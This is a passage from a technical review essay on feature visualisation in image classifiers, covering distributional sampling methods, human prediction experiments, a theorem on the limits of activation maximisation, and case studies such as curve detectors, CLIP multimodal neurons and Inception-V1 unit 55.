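The matching test concerns content, and the published pictures suggest that people would pass it easily. The other three tests concern naturalness. If their results matched the calculation's predictions, CLIP would account for the volcano but not for the photographic look. Training only on photographs cut into quarters would test layout and avoid the weakness of the 2016 experiment.

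Some of the images' appearance also comes from extra prompts. For many of the images, Fort and Whitaker added a reward for matching "octane render, unreal engine, ray tracing, volumetric lighting" and a penalty for matching "multiple exposure". A useful comparison would leave these prompts out.

### Sampling from a reweighted distribution of photographs

In the distributional view of Zhou and colleagues, published in May 2026, the aim is no longer to find the mode of exp(s(x) − λR(x)), as ascent with a penalty does. They propose to sample instead from

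q_β(x) = p(x) exp(β s(x)) / Z(β)

where p is the distribution of natural images, s is the activation of the chosen feature and β sets how strongly the activation counts. At β = 0 the samples are ordinary photographs.

Suppose that 90% of photographs have activation 0, 9% have activation 1 and 1% have activation 2. Weighting each photograph by exp(β × activation), with β = 2, changes these shares to 43%, 31% and 26%. Images with activation 2 become common, but those with activation 1 remain, whereas a search for the maximum would return only images with activation 2.

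This formula has a precise justification. Let KL(q‖p) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a distribution q departs from p and is zero only if they are the same. If q has the same average activation m as q_β, then

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + βm − log Z(β)

The last two terms are the same for every such q, so the total is smallest when q = q_β. Therefore, q_β is closer to natural images than any other distribution with the same average activation.

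The formula also connects several earlier methods. If s is a class's log-probability and β = 1, q_β is the distribution of photographs of that class under Bayes' rule, which the three-term update was meant to sample. If s is a logit and p is Gaussian noise, q_β is the density that Dai, Lu and Wu used in 2014.

Zhou and colleagues take the prior p from a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. At each step, the diffusion model predicts the finished image from the current noisy one. Their sampler, EnergyDPS, computes the feature's activation on this prediction, takes the gradient of that activation with respect to the noisy image, and adds a multiple of the gradient to the usual denoising step.

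EnergyDPS only approximates q_β because it uses one predicted image, whereas an exact correction would average exp(β s) over every finished image that the noisy one could lead to. The proof that the samples follow q_β assumes the exact correction. In the experiments, the program also stops pushing the activation up once it passes a set limit, which changes the distribution further.

### Ratings for 100 DINOv3 features

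The researchers tested 100 features of a convolutional DINOv3 model, found with a variant of a sparse autoencoder. They tuned each method to activate the features about as strongly as the four most activating ImageNet photographs. The average activations were 16.5 for MACO, 15.3 for DiffExplainer and 16.2 for EnergyDPS.

Raters saw four images for each feature without knowing the method. They described what the images had in common and scored how clear it was from 1 to 4.

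| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Human 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Human 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Human 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

Zhou and colleagues report average human ratings of 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, but these figures match the averages for only the first three of the four human raters. With all four included, the averages are 2.88, 2.02 and 1.79, so EnergyDPS is still well ahead but MACO is above DiffExplainer. Every rater preferred EnergyDPS, but by very different margins. The first human rater scored it 0.13 above MACO, and the third scored it 2.55 above.

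The comparison with MACO needs some caution because the baseline may not be the method that Fel and colleagues published. Its description expands the abbreviation differently and refers to optimising pixels directly, without mentioning fixed Fourier magnitudes. For DEXTER, the researchers report one feature for which its images reached an activation of 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. They argue that many internal features correspond to nothing that a short text can express.

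A larger problem is that the ratings measure whether four images share a clear theme, which gives an advantage to a generator of realistic images, whatever the feature responds to. The raters' descriptions also agreed with each other slightly more for EnergyDPS, but nobody checked whether the descriptions predict which new photographs activate the feature.

Another of their experiments does isolate the network's contribution. It used the same sampler and prior to make images for 100 individual neurons. GPT-5.4 gave the neuron images an average score of 2.24, compared with 2.90 for the feature images, and 28% of neurons scored above 2.5, compared with 74% of features. If the prior alone made the images clear, the two groups should have received similar scores.

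### How freely can the picture change at the same activation?

In a further test, Zhou and colleagues added a reward for matching a text about a great white shark. Over four samples, the images changed completely and their match with the text rose from about 4 to 41, while the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18. They could also make the image more like an arbitrary photograph, pixel by pixel, while keeping the activation nearly the same.

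They present this as a reason not to mix other goals into the search. The same concern applies to their own method, because the diffusion model is also an outside influence. If one feature is compatible with such different pictures, much of what a viewer sees in any one of them comes from the prior.

In one study, replacing the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on faces lowered a standard image-quality score from 0.58 to 0.48. The study advises interpreting the images relative to the chosen prior. The quality score can't show which parts of the content survived the change. Content that appears under both priors is more likely to come from the classifier, so the pairs of images would be worth comparing directly.

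Sampling images at different activation levels can also show responses that a single maximum would not. For one feature, samples with moderate activation showed green courts with painted lines, often with no ball. As the activation rose, a tennis ball appeared in every image and the surroundings varied more. The maximum alone would suggest that the feature detects only balls, although it also responds to the court.

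### Legible images can hide what the model responds to

A strong prior makes images legible by excluding patterns that photographs lack, even ones the network responds to. An image with p(x) = 0 also has zero density under q_β, however strongly it activates the feature, and a very low p(x) has almost the same effect. Suppose a patch of static activates a feature at 16 and an ordinary photograph activates it at 0, but the static's log-density under p is 2,000 lower. The static becomes more probable than the photograph under q_β only when β exceeds 125. At lower values of β, the samples would show photographs that activate the feature, with no sign that static activates it too.

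Zhou and colleagues accept that a prior of natural images can miss "non-natural but model-relevant evidence". Nguyen and colleagues raised a similar concern in their 2019 survey, but also cited the altered-photograph experiment as a sign that the 2016 generator was more flexible than expected.

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* gives a small example of an added prior hiding something the model responds to. CLIP responds to text in images, so without a penalty the optimised pictures tend to contain the requested words. Fort and Whitaker suppress this by penalising similarity to "Optical Character Recognition". The penalty improves the pictures, but they no longer show viewers that written words raise the score.

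A weak prior lets through the patterns that raise the activation most, which people usually can't interpret. The right strength depends on the purpose. Someone studying what a feature responds to in ordinary photographs can reasonably exclude patterns that look like static, but someone studying how an attacker could fool the network can't. Publishing images of the same feature at several prior strengths, with the activation each one reached, would let readers see which details depend on the prior.

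## Do the images predict how the network treats natural images?

Analysts mostly want to know how a classifier handles photographs. A feature visualisation helps with that only if seeing it helps people predict how a unit or class will respond to a new photograph. Several groups have tested this on volunteers and paid online workers. Instead of testing people, Geirhos and his co-authors compared the activations that feature visualisations and photographs produce inside a network, and proved a theorem about how little the peak of a function reveals about the rest of it.

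### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first test of this kind on units inside a network. They used the 2017 recipe to make feature visualisations for channels of GoogLeNet. In the main version of the task, each participant saw nine reference images that activate a channel very strongly and nine that activate it very weakly. The reference images were either feature visualisations or photographs. The participant also saw two new photographs, one from the top of the channel's activation range and one from the bottom, and had to pick the one from the top. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

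| Experiment | Reference images shown | Accuracy with feature visualisations | Accuracy with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 10 people | Nine strong, nine weak | 82% | 92% |
| Second, 23 people | Nine strong, nine weak | 72% | 91% |
| Second, 23 people | One strong | 64% | 73% |

Participants who saw no reference images did little better than chance, so the feature visualisations clearly helped. Photographs helped more. In the first experiment, participants who answered correctly were also more confident with photographs and responded about 3.7 seconds faster.

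Raw accuracy understates the gap between feature visualisations and photographs, because half of all guesses are right. If a participant knows the answer in a share k of trials and guesses in the rest, accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so k is twice the accuracy minus one. By this estimate, the small group in the first experiment knew the answer in 64% of trials with feature visualisations and 84% with photographs. For another small group in the second experiment, with the same display, the estimate was much lower for feature visualisations, at 44%, but nearly the same for photographs, at 82%.

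People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than people who didn't, and both groups did better with photographs than with feature visualisations. Accuracy was slightly higher for channels the researchers had picked for their clear pictures than for random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the feature visualisations were, and a few found them exhausting to look at.

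One objection is that the comparison favours photographs, since the participants also had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want explanations of how units behave on natural inputs, and that the freedom to depart from natural images is supposed to be an advantage of feature visualisation. This is a fair answer for anyone choosing a tool, but it does not fully address the claim by Olah and colleagues that optimisation isolates the causes of an activation. Suppose a channel responds to dogs' noses. The photographs that activate it most will show dogs, often on grass. A participant can then pick the photograph with a dog on grass, and do nearly as well in this task as someone who knows the cause, without knowing whether the nose, the dog or the grass matters.

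### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed a task in which this shortcut does not work (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, 2021). They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square covering 16% of the image. The square sits where it lowers the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to say which copy activates the channel more strongly. Both copies show the same scene, so participants have to know which part of it activates the channel.

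The researchers used 18 channels, two from each of nine layers. They recruited 323 online workers and analysed the answers of the 250 who passed the attention checks, 50 for each kind of reference image.

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine feature visualisations | 67% |
| Nine photographs, or five photographs and four feature visualisations, or nine photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

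Feature visualisations raised accuracy by seven percentage points over showing no reference images, but did no better than the alternatives. A simple rule, such as choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered, could have reached 63% without any reference images.

This is weak support for the claim that feature visualisations reveal causes, because they should have done better than photographs here and they didn't. But photographs lost the lead of 9 to 19 points they had in the earlier task once participants could no longer rely on things that accompany the cause, which is the least we would expect if Olah and colleagues' argument is right. The margins of error (two standard errors) are three to five points for each group, so the study could easily have missed a true difference of five points in either direction.

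The results for the blurred photographs suggest that the difficulty of the task also limited accuracy. These photographs show participants directly which patch of each reference photograph matters most, yet accuracy was no higher. Two of the researchers, who had designed the task, took it themselves and scored only one to six points above the online workers. Some trials were probably almost impossible to answer, either because the two squares overlapped or because covering either place lowered the activation by nearly the same amount. Accuracy tended to rise with the difference in activation. It also varied widely between channels, from well above average for one that seemed to respond to yellow and black to clearly below 50% for another.

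### Do newer methods help people more?

Both experiments used the 2017 recipe on the network its makers had tuned it for. Fel and colleagues repeated the occlusion task with 191 people recruited online to test MACO, which fixes an image's Fourier magnitudes. Each person saw images from the 2017 recipe, MACO images with the transparency map, MACO images without it, or no reference images. The units were class outputs of VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. In the answers of 174 participants, both kinds of MACO image significantly raised the odds of a correct answer compared with the 2017 recipe. Images from the 2017 recipe did not differ significantly from no reference images. The vision transformer was harder to predict than the other two networks.

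The 2017 recipe had helped a little with hidden channels of GoogLeNet, but it gave no detectable help with the class outputs of these networks. None of the four groups saw photographs as references, so the experiment can't show whether MACO's images now help as much as photographs do.

Görgün and colleagues ran two studies in 2025 to test VITAL, which generates images whose activations match those of real photographs. In one, 58 people rated how well generated images fitted a class name and how well images for inner units fitted photographs that activate those units. They also described other images in their own words. VITAL did far better than MACO on all three tasks. A text model scored how similar the descriptions of class images were to the true class name, and the median score was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL.

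None of these tasks requires participants to predict what the network will do. A participant shown a good picture of an espresso will write "espresso", but anyone studying that output already knows what it stands for. The ratings for inner units are also partly circular, because VITAL uses such photographs to build its images.

The other study is more informative. It used the occlusion task with 42 people, four class outputs and nine inner units, all from ResNet-50. The percentages correspond exactly to 42 answers per method for the classes and 126 for the inner units, which gives these counts:

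| Images | Correct, class outputs | Correct, inner units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 42 of 42 (100%) | 120 of 126 (95.2%) |
| DeepInversion | 42 of 42 (100%) | – |
| MACO | 39 of 42 (92.9%) | 112 of 126 (88.9%) |
| 2017 Fourier recipe | 38 of 42 (90.5%) | 110 of 126 (87.3%) |

VITAL scored highest for inner units, but for classes it led MACO by only three answers. MACO led the 2017 recipe by one answer for classes and two for inner units, so this study adds almost no evidence that MACO is the better of the two. The 2017 recipe also scored 87% here, against 67% in the 2021 experiment. Different networks, units and photographs can easily produce a gap that large, and with only 13 units the choice of units matters a lot. Without a group that saw no reference images, we also can't tell how much of the 87% came from the photographs alone. Görgün and colleagues report results only for generated images,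 so this study, like MACO's, does not show whether the best current method beats a handful of photographs.

### Other networks, including larger ones

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same choice between two photographs to test nine networks. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million captioned images. More than 1,900 online workers gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, with 30 people judging each unit.

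Larger networks were no easier to interpret. With photographs as references, participants scored about 80% for every network, and did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet. With feature visualisations, accuracy tended to be lower for the networks that classify ImageNet best. There were two reasons to expect larger networks to be easier. Networks trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's, and a network with more units has less need to make each one respond to several things.

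Part of that decline may come from the recipe, because the researchers could adjust only a few of its settings for the other networks, mainly the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term. They set these so that the images activated each unit to a similar degree.

For every network, including an adversarially trained (robust) ResNet-50, feature visualisations helped people less than photographs did. But the robust ResNet-50's visualisations helped substantially more than the ordinary ResNet-50's, and significantly more than those of every other network except GoogLeNet. Adversarial training therefore makes the pictures more useful for predicting responses to photographs, as well as prettier.

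Even the 80% accuracy comes from an easy version of the task, in which the two photographs in each trial came from opposite ends of the unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues report that accuracy drops dramatically when the difference is less extreme. A person may therefore recognise what activates a unit most but have little idea how it responds to most photographs.

One argument in the dispute about densities is that adding the same function to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. This argument does not apply to hidden units, which the experiments of 2020, 2021 and 2023 all used. The pictures of these units contained usable information, but never more than photographs did, so something other than this property of softmax must limit them.

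### Does the network process the images like photographs?

Geirhos and colleagues looked for that limit in the network itself. They chose the last layer of GoogLeNet because each of its units stands for a known class. A good synthetic image for "cat" should activate much the same units in the layers below as photographs of cats do.

They picked ten classes at random and made ten feature visualisations for each with the 2017 recipe. For every layer, they listed all the activations caused by one image and by another, then computed the Spearman correlation, which compares the two lists by rank. To make layers comparable, they rescaled the result:

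similarity = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_vis is the average correlation between a feature visualisation and photographs of its own class, r_same is the average for two photographs of the same class, and r_diff is the average for two photographs of different classes. If these were 0.21, 0.30 and 0.20 in some layer, the similarity would be 0.1. A similarity of 1 means that the network treats the visualisation like another photograph of its class, and a similarity of 0 means that the network treats it like a photograph of a different class.

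On their conference poster, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues report that the similarity between activations for visualisations and for photographs of the same class stays near zero through the first two thirds of the layers. In these layers, a "cat" visualisation and a photograph of a pizza produce activations about equally similar to those for a photograph of a cat. The similarity rises only in the last third. The researchers conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

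A reviewer suggested that the early layers might process feature visualisations differently because they process any unusual image differently, so the researchers computed r_same for two other collections of photographs. One was a newer test set for the same ImageNet classes, on which standard networks are 10 to 15 percentage points less accurate, and the other contained only objects that belong to no ImageNet class. In both, photographs of the same class resembled each other much more than feature visualisations resemble ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Moderate unfamiliarity is therefore not enough to explain the result, though feature visualisations may be stranger than the photographs in either collection.

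A low value in the earliest layers means little, because those layers respond to edges and colours, and two photographs of cats need not share either. The researchers accept this and rely mainly on the middle layers, which supposedly respond to parts of objects. The comparison also treats each position separately, so the largest layer has 802,816 values (64 channels at 112 by 112 positions). Optimised images often fill the frame with copies of a pattern, so they could activate the right channels in places where a photograph has only background. Two photographs of cats also differ in layout, which lowers r_same, but probably not as much. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much of the mismatch comes from layout.

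The test also covers only one visualisation method, one network and the units of one layer, and Geirhos and colleagues say that other networks might give different results. VITAL would probably score higher by design, but a higher score wouldn't show that its images reveal what a unit responds to. If every photograph of a cow in the training set shows grass, a unit could respond only to the grass, and a feature visualisation showing a realistic cow in a field would still pass the test.

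The test does establish that, in this network, an image can raise a class's logit without producing the intermediate activations that photographs of the class produce. This fits the evidence that almost every point in image space is close to a region that is classified confidently, and it gives good reason to distrust the details of class images made with the 2017 recipe. Geirhos and his co-authors also showed that altering a network can make its feature visualisations misleading while barely changing its accuracy.

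### How much can a maximum reveal?

The theorem concerns activation maximisation in general. Geirhos and colleagues treat a unit as a function f that takes an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 and returns an activation between 0 and 1. They assume that a perfect search finds the image x_min with the lowest activation, f_min, and the image x_max with the highest, f_max. A decoder is any rule that turns these two images and two values into a prediction of f(x) for every possible image x.

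One decoder ignores the images and always predicts the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2. Every activation lies between f_min and f_max, so this prediction is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no decoder is guaranteed to do better. For any decoder and any network f, there is a network f′ with the same x_min, x_max, f_min and f_max for which the decoder's largest error is at least

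(f_max − f_min) / 2

Two functions of a single pixel show why:

| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| f₂(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so an analyst receives the same information about each. But at x = 0.5 one is 0 and the other is 1. Whatever the analyst predicts there will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them, and the midpoint does no worse than that. The analyst can't even say whether the activation at x = 0.5 is nearer the maximum or the minimum. (Both functions have a flat stretch, where the extreme value occurs at many points. A very slight tilt would make each extreme unique and hardly change the argument.)

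Knowing that the function is a neural network doesn't help, because tiny networks with ReLU units compute both:

f₁(x) = 2 max(0, x − 0.5)

f₂(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 0.5)

Knowing that the network was trained doesn't help either. If the label is 1 with probability f₁(x), then f₁ is the best possible predictor of the label, and likewise for f₂ if the probability is f₂(x).

Prediction becomes possible only when the analyst already knows a good deal about the function:

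| What the analyst knows about f | Can a decoder be sure to beat the midpoint? | Can it tell which extreme f(x) is nearer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or that f is a neural network, a trained network, piecewise linear or monotonic | No | No |
| f is convex (it curves upwards everywhere) | Perhaps, but the error can still reach a quarter of the range | No |
| f changes by at most L per unit of distance | Only if L is small | Only if L is small |
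| f is a weighted sum of two or more pixels plus a constant | Only for some positions of the extremes | Only for some positions of the extremes |
| f is a straight line in one pixel | Yes, exactly | Yes |
| f is constant | Yes, exactly | Yes |

The limit L matters because f₁ and f₂ have to climb twice as steeply as a straight line between the two extremes, so an analyst who knows that the unit never changes that fast can rule out both. Robust classifiers tend to change more slowly as the image changes, which fits the finding that people predicted responses better from a robust network's pictures. Nobody has shown that any real network has an L small enough for the guarantee.

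It may seem odd that a weighted sum is on the difficult side of the table. Take two pixels, with f₁ = x₁ and f₂ = 1 − x₂. Both functions are 0 when the pixels are (0, 1) and 1 when they are (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. The trouble comes from the box that holds each pixel between 0 and 1, which forces the extremes into its corners and hides the sizes of the weights. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularising the search could avoid it. The rule in the original 2009 method, which fixes the image's overall size at ρ, does so completely. The maximising image then points in the direction of the weights w, and

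w = (f_max − f_min) x_max / (2ρ²)

The constant is the midpoint of f_max and f_min, so an analyst can predict every activation exactly, however many pixels the image has. Activation maximisation therefore fully describes a first-layer unit before its nonlinear step. The theorem's pessimistic conclusion applies to deeper units, which are the ones people need the method for.

### Is worst-case prediction a fair test of understanding?

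The theorem concerns a decoder's largest error on any possible image, for the least favourable function. This is a severe standard, and using average error instead can reverse the conclusion. In the one-pixel example, suppose an analyst draws a straight line between the two extremes and predicts f(x) = x. The largest error is 0.5, the same as for the midpoint, but the average error over all x is 0.25 for both functions, against 0.375 for the midpoint. So for this pair of functions, knowing where the extremes are does help on average.

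A more serious problem is that the theorem also applies to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that two functions can agree on the five or ten photographs that activate them most and differ almost everywhere else. Yet participants shown such photographs reached 92% accuracy. Because the theorem applies to both kinds of image, it can't explain why feature visualisations do worse than photographs, and it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

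Geirhos and his co-authors argue that their theorem is compatible with people's success. An observer may happen to read one unit correctly, but for each such unit there exists another with the same extremes that the observer would get wrong, and nobody can know in advance which kind they are looking at. This is mathematically correct, but a function that could exist need not turn up in a trained network. If misleading units were as common as helpful ones, participants would average about 50%, but they averaged well above that. In the occlusion experiment, they scored clearly below chance on only one of the 18 channels. An analyst who picks a random channel from such a network therefore knows in advance that a prediction from the picture is more likely to be right than wrong.

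How often training produces misleading units is an open question. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions that training could easily learn, but that answering the question would require a much better theory of what training produces. They tested one consequence of their view, that units closer to linear should be easier to interpret. For each of 84 GoogLeNet units, they started the search from photographs that strongly activate the unit and measured how much the gradient changed direction. People had tended to interpret a unit better when its gradient changed direction less in the first steps (rank correlation −0.36). A second measure, how far the whole path departed from a straight line, showed no relation to people's performance (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

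The experiments with people have the opposite fault, because telling a unit's strongest photograph from its weakest is about the easiest prediction possible. A test that matches what analysts need would have people predict which of two ordinary photographs activates the unit more. It would compare their accuracy when they are given feature visualisations, reference photographs or no references. People were less accurate on less extreme pairs, which suggests that the results would be disappointing.

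A defender could answer that the method was never meant for prediction. Geirhos and colleagues themselves recommend it only for exploration, and they repeat the long-standing advice of Olah and his co-authors to use the images together with dataset examples. In the occlusion experiment, a group shown five photographs and four feature visualisations was as accurate as a group shown only photographs. The combination may be most useful when the two point to different features. If the photographs all show dogs and the optimised image shows only fur, an analyst can cover the fur in a few photographs and measure whether the activation falls.

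## What has feature visualisation found that other evidence confirms?

Feature visualisations can suggest what a unit responds to, even when they predict its responses no better than photographs do. Researchers can then check the suggestion in other ways. Defenders of activation maximisation can cite several findings made this way, but the tests vary widely in strength, and photographs alone might have led to some of the same ideas.

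### The dumbbell and the arm

Google's 2015 picture of dumbbells with muscular arms attached is probably the best-known result, but it is one of the least tested. Mordvintsev and his co-authors suspected that the training photographs included few or no dumbbells without arms, and suggested that visualisations like this one could help correct mistakes in training. Their post reports no count of the training photographs and no test on dumbbells without arms.

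The picture supports only the narrower conclusion that drawing an arm raised the dumbbell score. The density reading applies fully here because this is a class image. Arms are common in photographs of people lifting dumbbells, so a density of dumbbell photographs would give images with arms a higher probability, whether or not arms affect the label.

ImageNet also has a class for barbells, which people lift with their arms too. Suppose a photograph of a dumbbell on the floor gets a dumbbell logit of 6 and a barbell logit of 5. The dumbbell then has 73% of the two classes' combined probability. If adding an arm raises both logits by 3, the share stays at 73%. If it raises the dumbbell logit by 3 and the barbell logit by only 1, the share rises to 95%. A search that maximises the dumbbell logit gains 3 points from the arm in both cases, so the resulting picture can't show which case is real.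 Painting the arms out of some photographs and comparing the probabilities would distinguish the two cases. The Google team's suspicion is plausible, since the experiments with DEXTER covered 15 classes for which a classifier relies on things that accompany the object.

### Curve detectors

The evidence is much stronger for the curve detectors, ten units in 3b, an early layer of Inception-V1. Their feature visualisations show brightly coloured arcs, each at a different angle. *Curve Detectors* (2020) says that reading these pictures is "a bit of a skill" and advises readers to concentrate on the shape. A viewer can't tell from the pictures alone that the colours should be ignored, so the researchers needed tests that vary one property at a time.

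One such test produces a tuning curve, a standard tool in neuroscience. The researchers drew artificial arcs, rotated them in steps and recorded a unit's activation at each angle. A unit that detects arcs at 40 degrees should respond most strongly at that angle and less as the arc turns away from it. The researchers could vary the arc's radius or colour in the same way.

The article also sorts photographs that activate the units at different strengths, including weakly. Edges and angles produced weak activations, which the article describes as a natural extension of the way the network detects curves. It concludes that the units have no meaningful secondary function, or at most a rare one.

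These tests largely avoid the problem raised by Geirhos and his co-authors. Their theorem concerns an analyst who knows only which images activate a unit most and least. A tuning curve and a sorted set of photographs also show the unit's responses across much of the range in between, at least for the kinds of image tested.

The weights provide a further check. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the activations in the layer below, so its weights show which patterns should raise its activation and where in its field of view they should be. A curve detector should have positive weights for lines that follow the arc and negative weights for lines that cut across it, and researchers found roughly this arrangement. They later wrote such weights by hand, without training, and got units that respond to curves similarly. This is strong evidence because a mistaken account of the units would be unlikely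 to produce working replacements.

The density reading does not undermine this result, because the units are in the middle of the network and do not feed a softmax, and the other evidence would be enough without any feature visualisations. But the visualisations may only have made the pattern quicker to spot, since the photographs that activate the units most also contain curves.

*A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes another unit in the same layer, unit 372, whose activations correlate best with cats out of a list of labelled concepts. On closer inspection, the unit appears to detect whiskers that point to the left, so labelling it "cat" would be misleading. The article also uses feature visualisations as names for units, because hundreds of index numbers are hard to remember, and an image can serve as a name without fully explaining the unit.

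### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) found units in the part of CLIP that processes images that respond to the same subject in several forms. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". Neuroscientists had earlier found cells in the human brain that respond similarly to photographs, drawings and the written name of a particular person.

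The feature visualisations contained faces, logos and lettering, which suggested that these units respond to writing as well as to objects. The researchers tested this by sticking a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, which CLIP then classified as an iPod. One unit responded to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs, so they also placed dollar signs over photographs of other things, and CLIP often classified these as piggy banks. The second test supports feature visualisation more convincingly, because the researchers used what a single unit responds to to correctly predict a mistake by the whole model.

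Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in CLIP models of every size but concentrated on a medium-sized one. They had trouble getting feature visualisation to work on the largest models, for reasons that remain unclear. They also used a variant of the method that steers the search towards a chosen kind of image, such as a face or lettering. An analyst who steers the search towards faces learns little about a unit from getting a face, but learns more from whose face it is, because the same steering produces different faces for different units.

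Hidden units are outside the argument about softmax, and in CLIP that argument is weaker even for the final scores. CLIP learns by matching images and captions in both directions. For each image it applies a softmax over captions, and for each caption it applies a softmax over images. Adding a function g(x) to every score of image x cancels in the first softmax but not in the second, so training does constrain g. At the ideal solution, the score of image x with caption t is

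s(x, t) = log p(x|t) − log p(x) + constant

This score measures how much more common an image is with the caption than without it. An ideal CLIP score would therefore be highest for images that are distinctive of a caption, which aren't necessarily the most typical ones. The noise images found by Salvatore et al. show that real CLIP models are far from this ideal on unusual images.

### Cats, cars and V shapes

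Unit 55 in layer 4e of Inception-V1 is the standard example of a unit that seems to respond to unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* shows images for it that contain cats, foxes and cars, and treats such cases as a sign that single units may be the wrong thing to study. Many researchers came to explain these cases by superposition, the hypothesis that a network with too few units stores unrelated things in the same unit because they rarely interfere with each other.

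Cammarata helped to establish that view, but he rejects it for Inception-V1 in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis. He now believes that unit 55 detects V shapes. A news report by 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, lists some of the evidence: a fox's pointed face, a flame, the front of a car and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat all raise the unit's activation, while round faces, balls and wheels lower it.

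Feature visualisation is part of this evidence. Cammarata's team blames some of the earlier confusion on the image search. ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, so a search for the highest possible activation also picks up whiskers and fur, which makes the unit look like an animal detector. The team adjusted the regularisation to keep the search close to the way real images activate the unit. They also searched for images that minimise the activation, which can rule out explanations. Wheels lower the unit's activation, as we would expect if it detects pointed shapes, whereas there would be no obvious reason for this if it detected animals and vehicles.

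The images still aren't reliable on their own, because the method produced a misleading picture for years and the new reading depends on a new choice of image prior. Photographs of flames and fireboats are better evidence, because they activate the unit and someone who believed it detected cats and cars would not have predicted that. Plain drawings of Vs at different angles and widths could provide a tuning curve, as the artificial arcs did for the curve detectors.

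The essay also re-examines the main published example of superposition in a vision network, a circuit in which a car signal seemed to spread into a group of dog units. According to 高, the old search had become stuck among images of dogs, which are far more common than cars in the training data. Cammarata's team used AI agents to trace gradients through the circuit and cut connections one at a time. From these tests they concluded that, contrary to the feature visualisations, the units detect objects that face the camera and look symmetrical, whether cars or dogs. Cammarata adds that no later unit reads the combination that was supposed to hide the car.

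Another experiment directly tested superposition, the idea that networks mix unrelated things in the same unit when they have too few units. The team cut layer 3b from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Superposition predicts that these ten units should have been incoherent, but 高 reports that all ten were interpretable and covered broader categories. For example, one unit responded to curves and rings in general, replacing the ten curve detectors.

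The essay reports that almost none of the units in the last layer of the original Inception-V1 were easy to interpret. In a version with the same size and training data, but with the kind of architectural changes that newer networks use to help their deep layers learn, 99–100% were. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly interpretable. He blames the earlier difficulty on the architecture as well as weak tools, so the improvement should not be credited to better images alone.

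The figure counts units whose role seems easy to state, not units whose responses people can predict. In the 2023 tests by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, people did slightly worse on newer networks than on Inception-V1 even with photographs as references, so an outdated feature visualisation method cannot explain the difference. Their units came from many layers, though, while Cammarata's figure covers only the last layer of networks he trained himself. A test on randomly chosen units from his networks, using photographs from the middle of each unit's range, would show whether the two results conflict.

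Other researchers have been cautious. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises replies first reported by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata himself said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. In these remarks, none of them disputes the new reading of unit 55.

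Much of the later debate concerns language models, where researchers study text instead of optimised images. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 language models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment, but a larger number in total. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that pushes the model towards the word "John", whether the prompt is about a program that cracks passwords or about who wrote one of the Gospels. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. Feature visualisation in image classifiers has the same limitation, since it shows what activates a unit but not what the unit then does.

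### Sparse autoencoders and concept directions

Researchers who doubt that single units are the right thing to study can visualise combinations of units instead. A sparse autoencoder finds such combinations without labels. It turns the activations h of one layer into a longer list of numbers z, then reconstructs h from z:

ĥ = Dz + b

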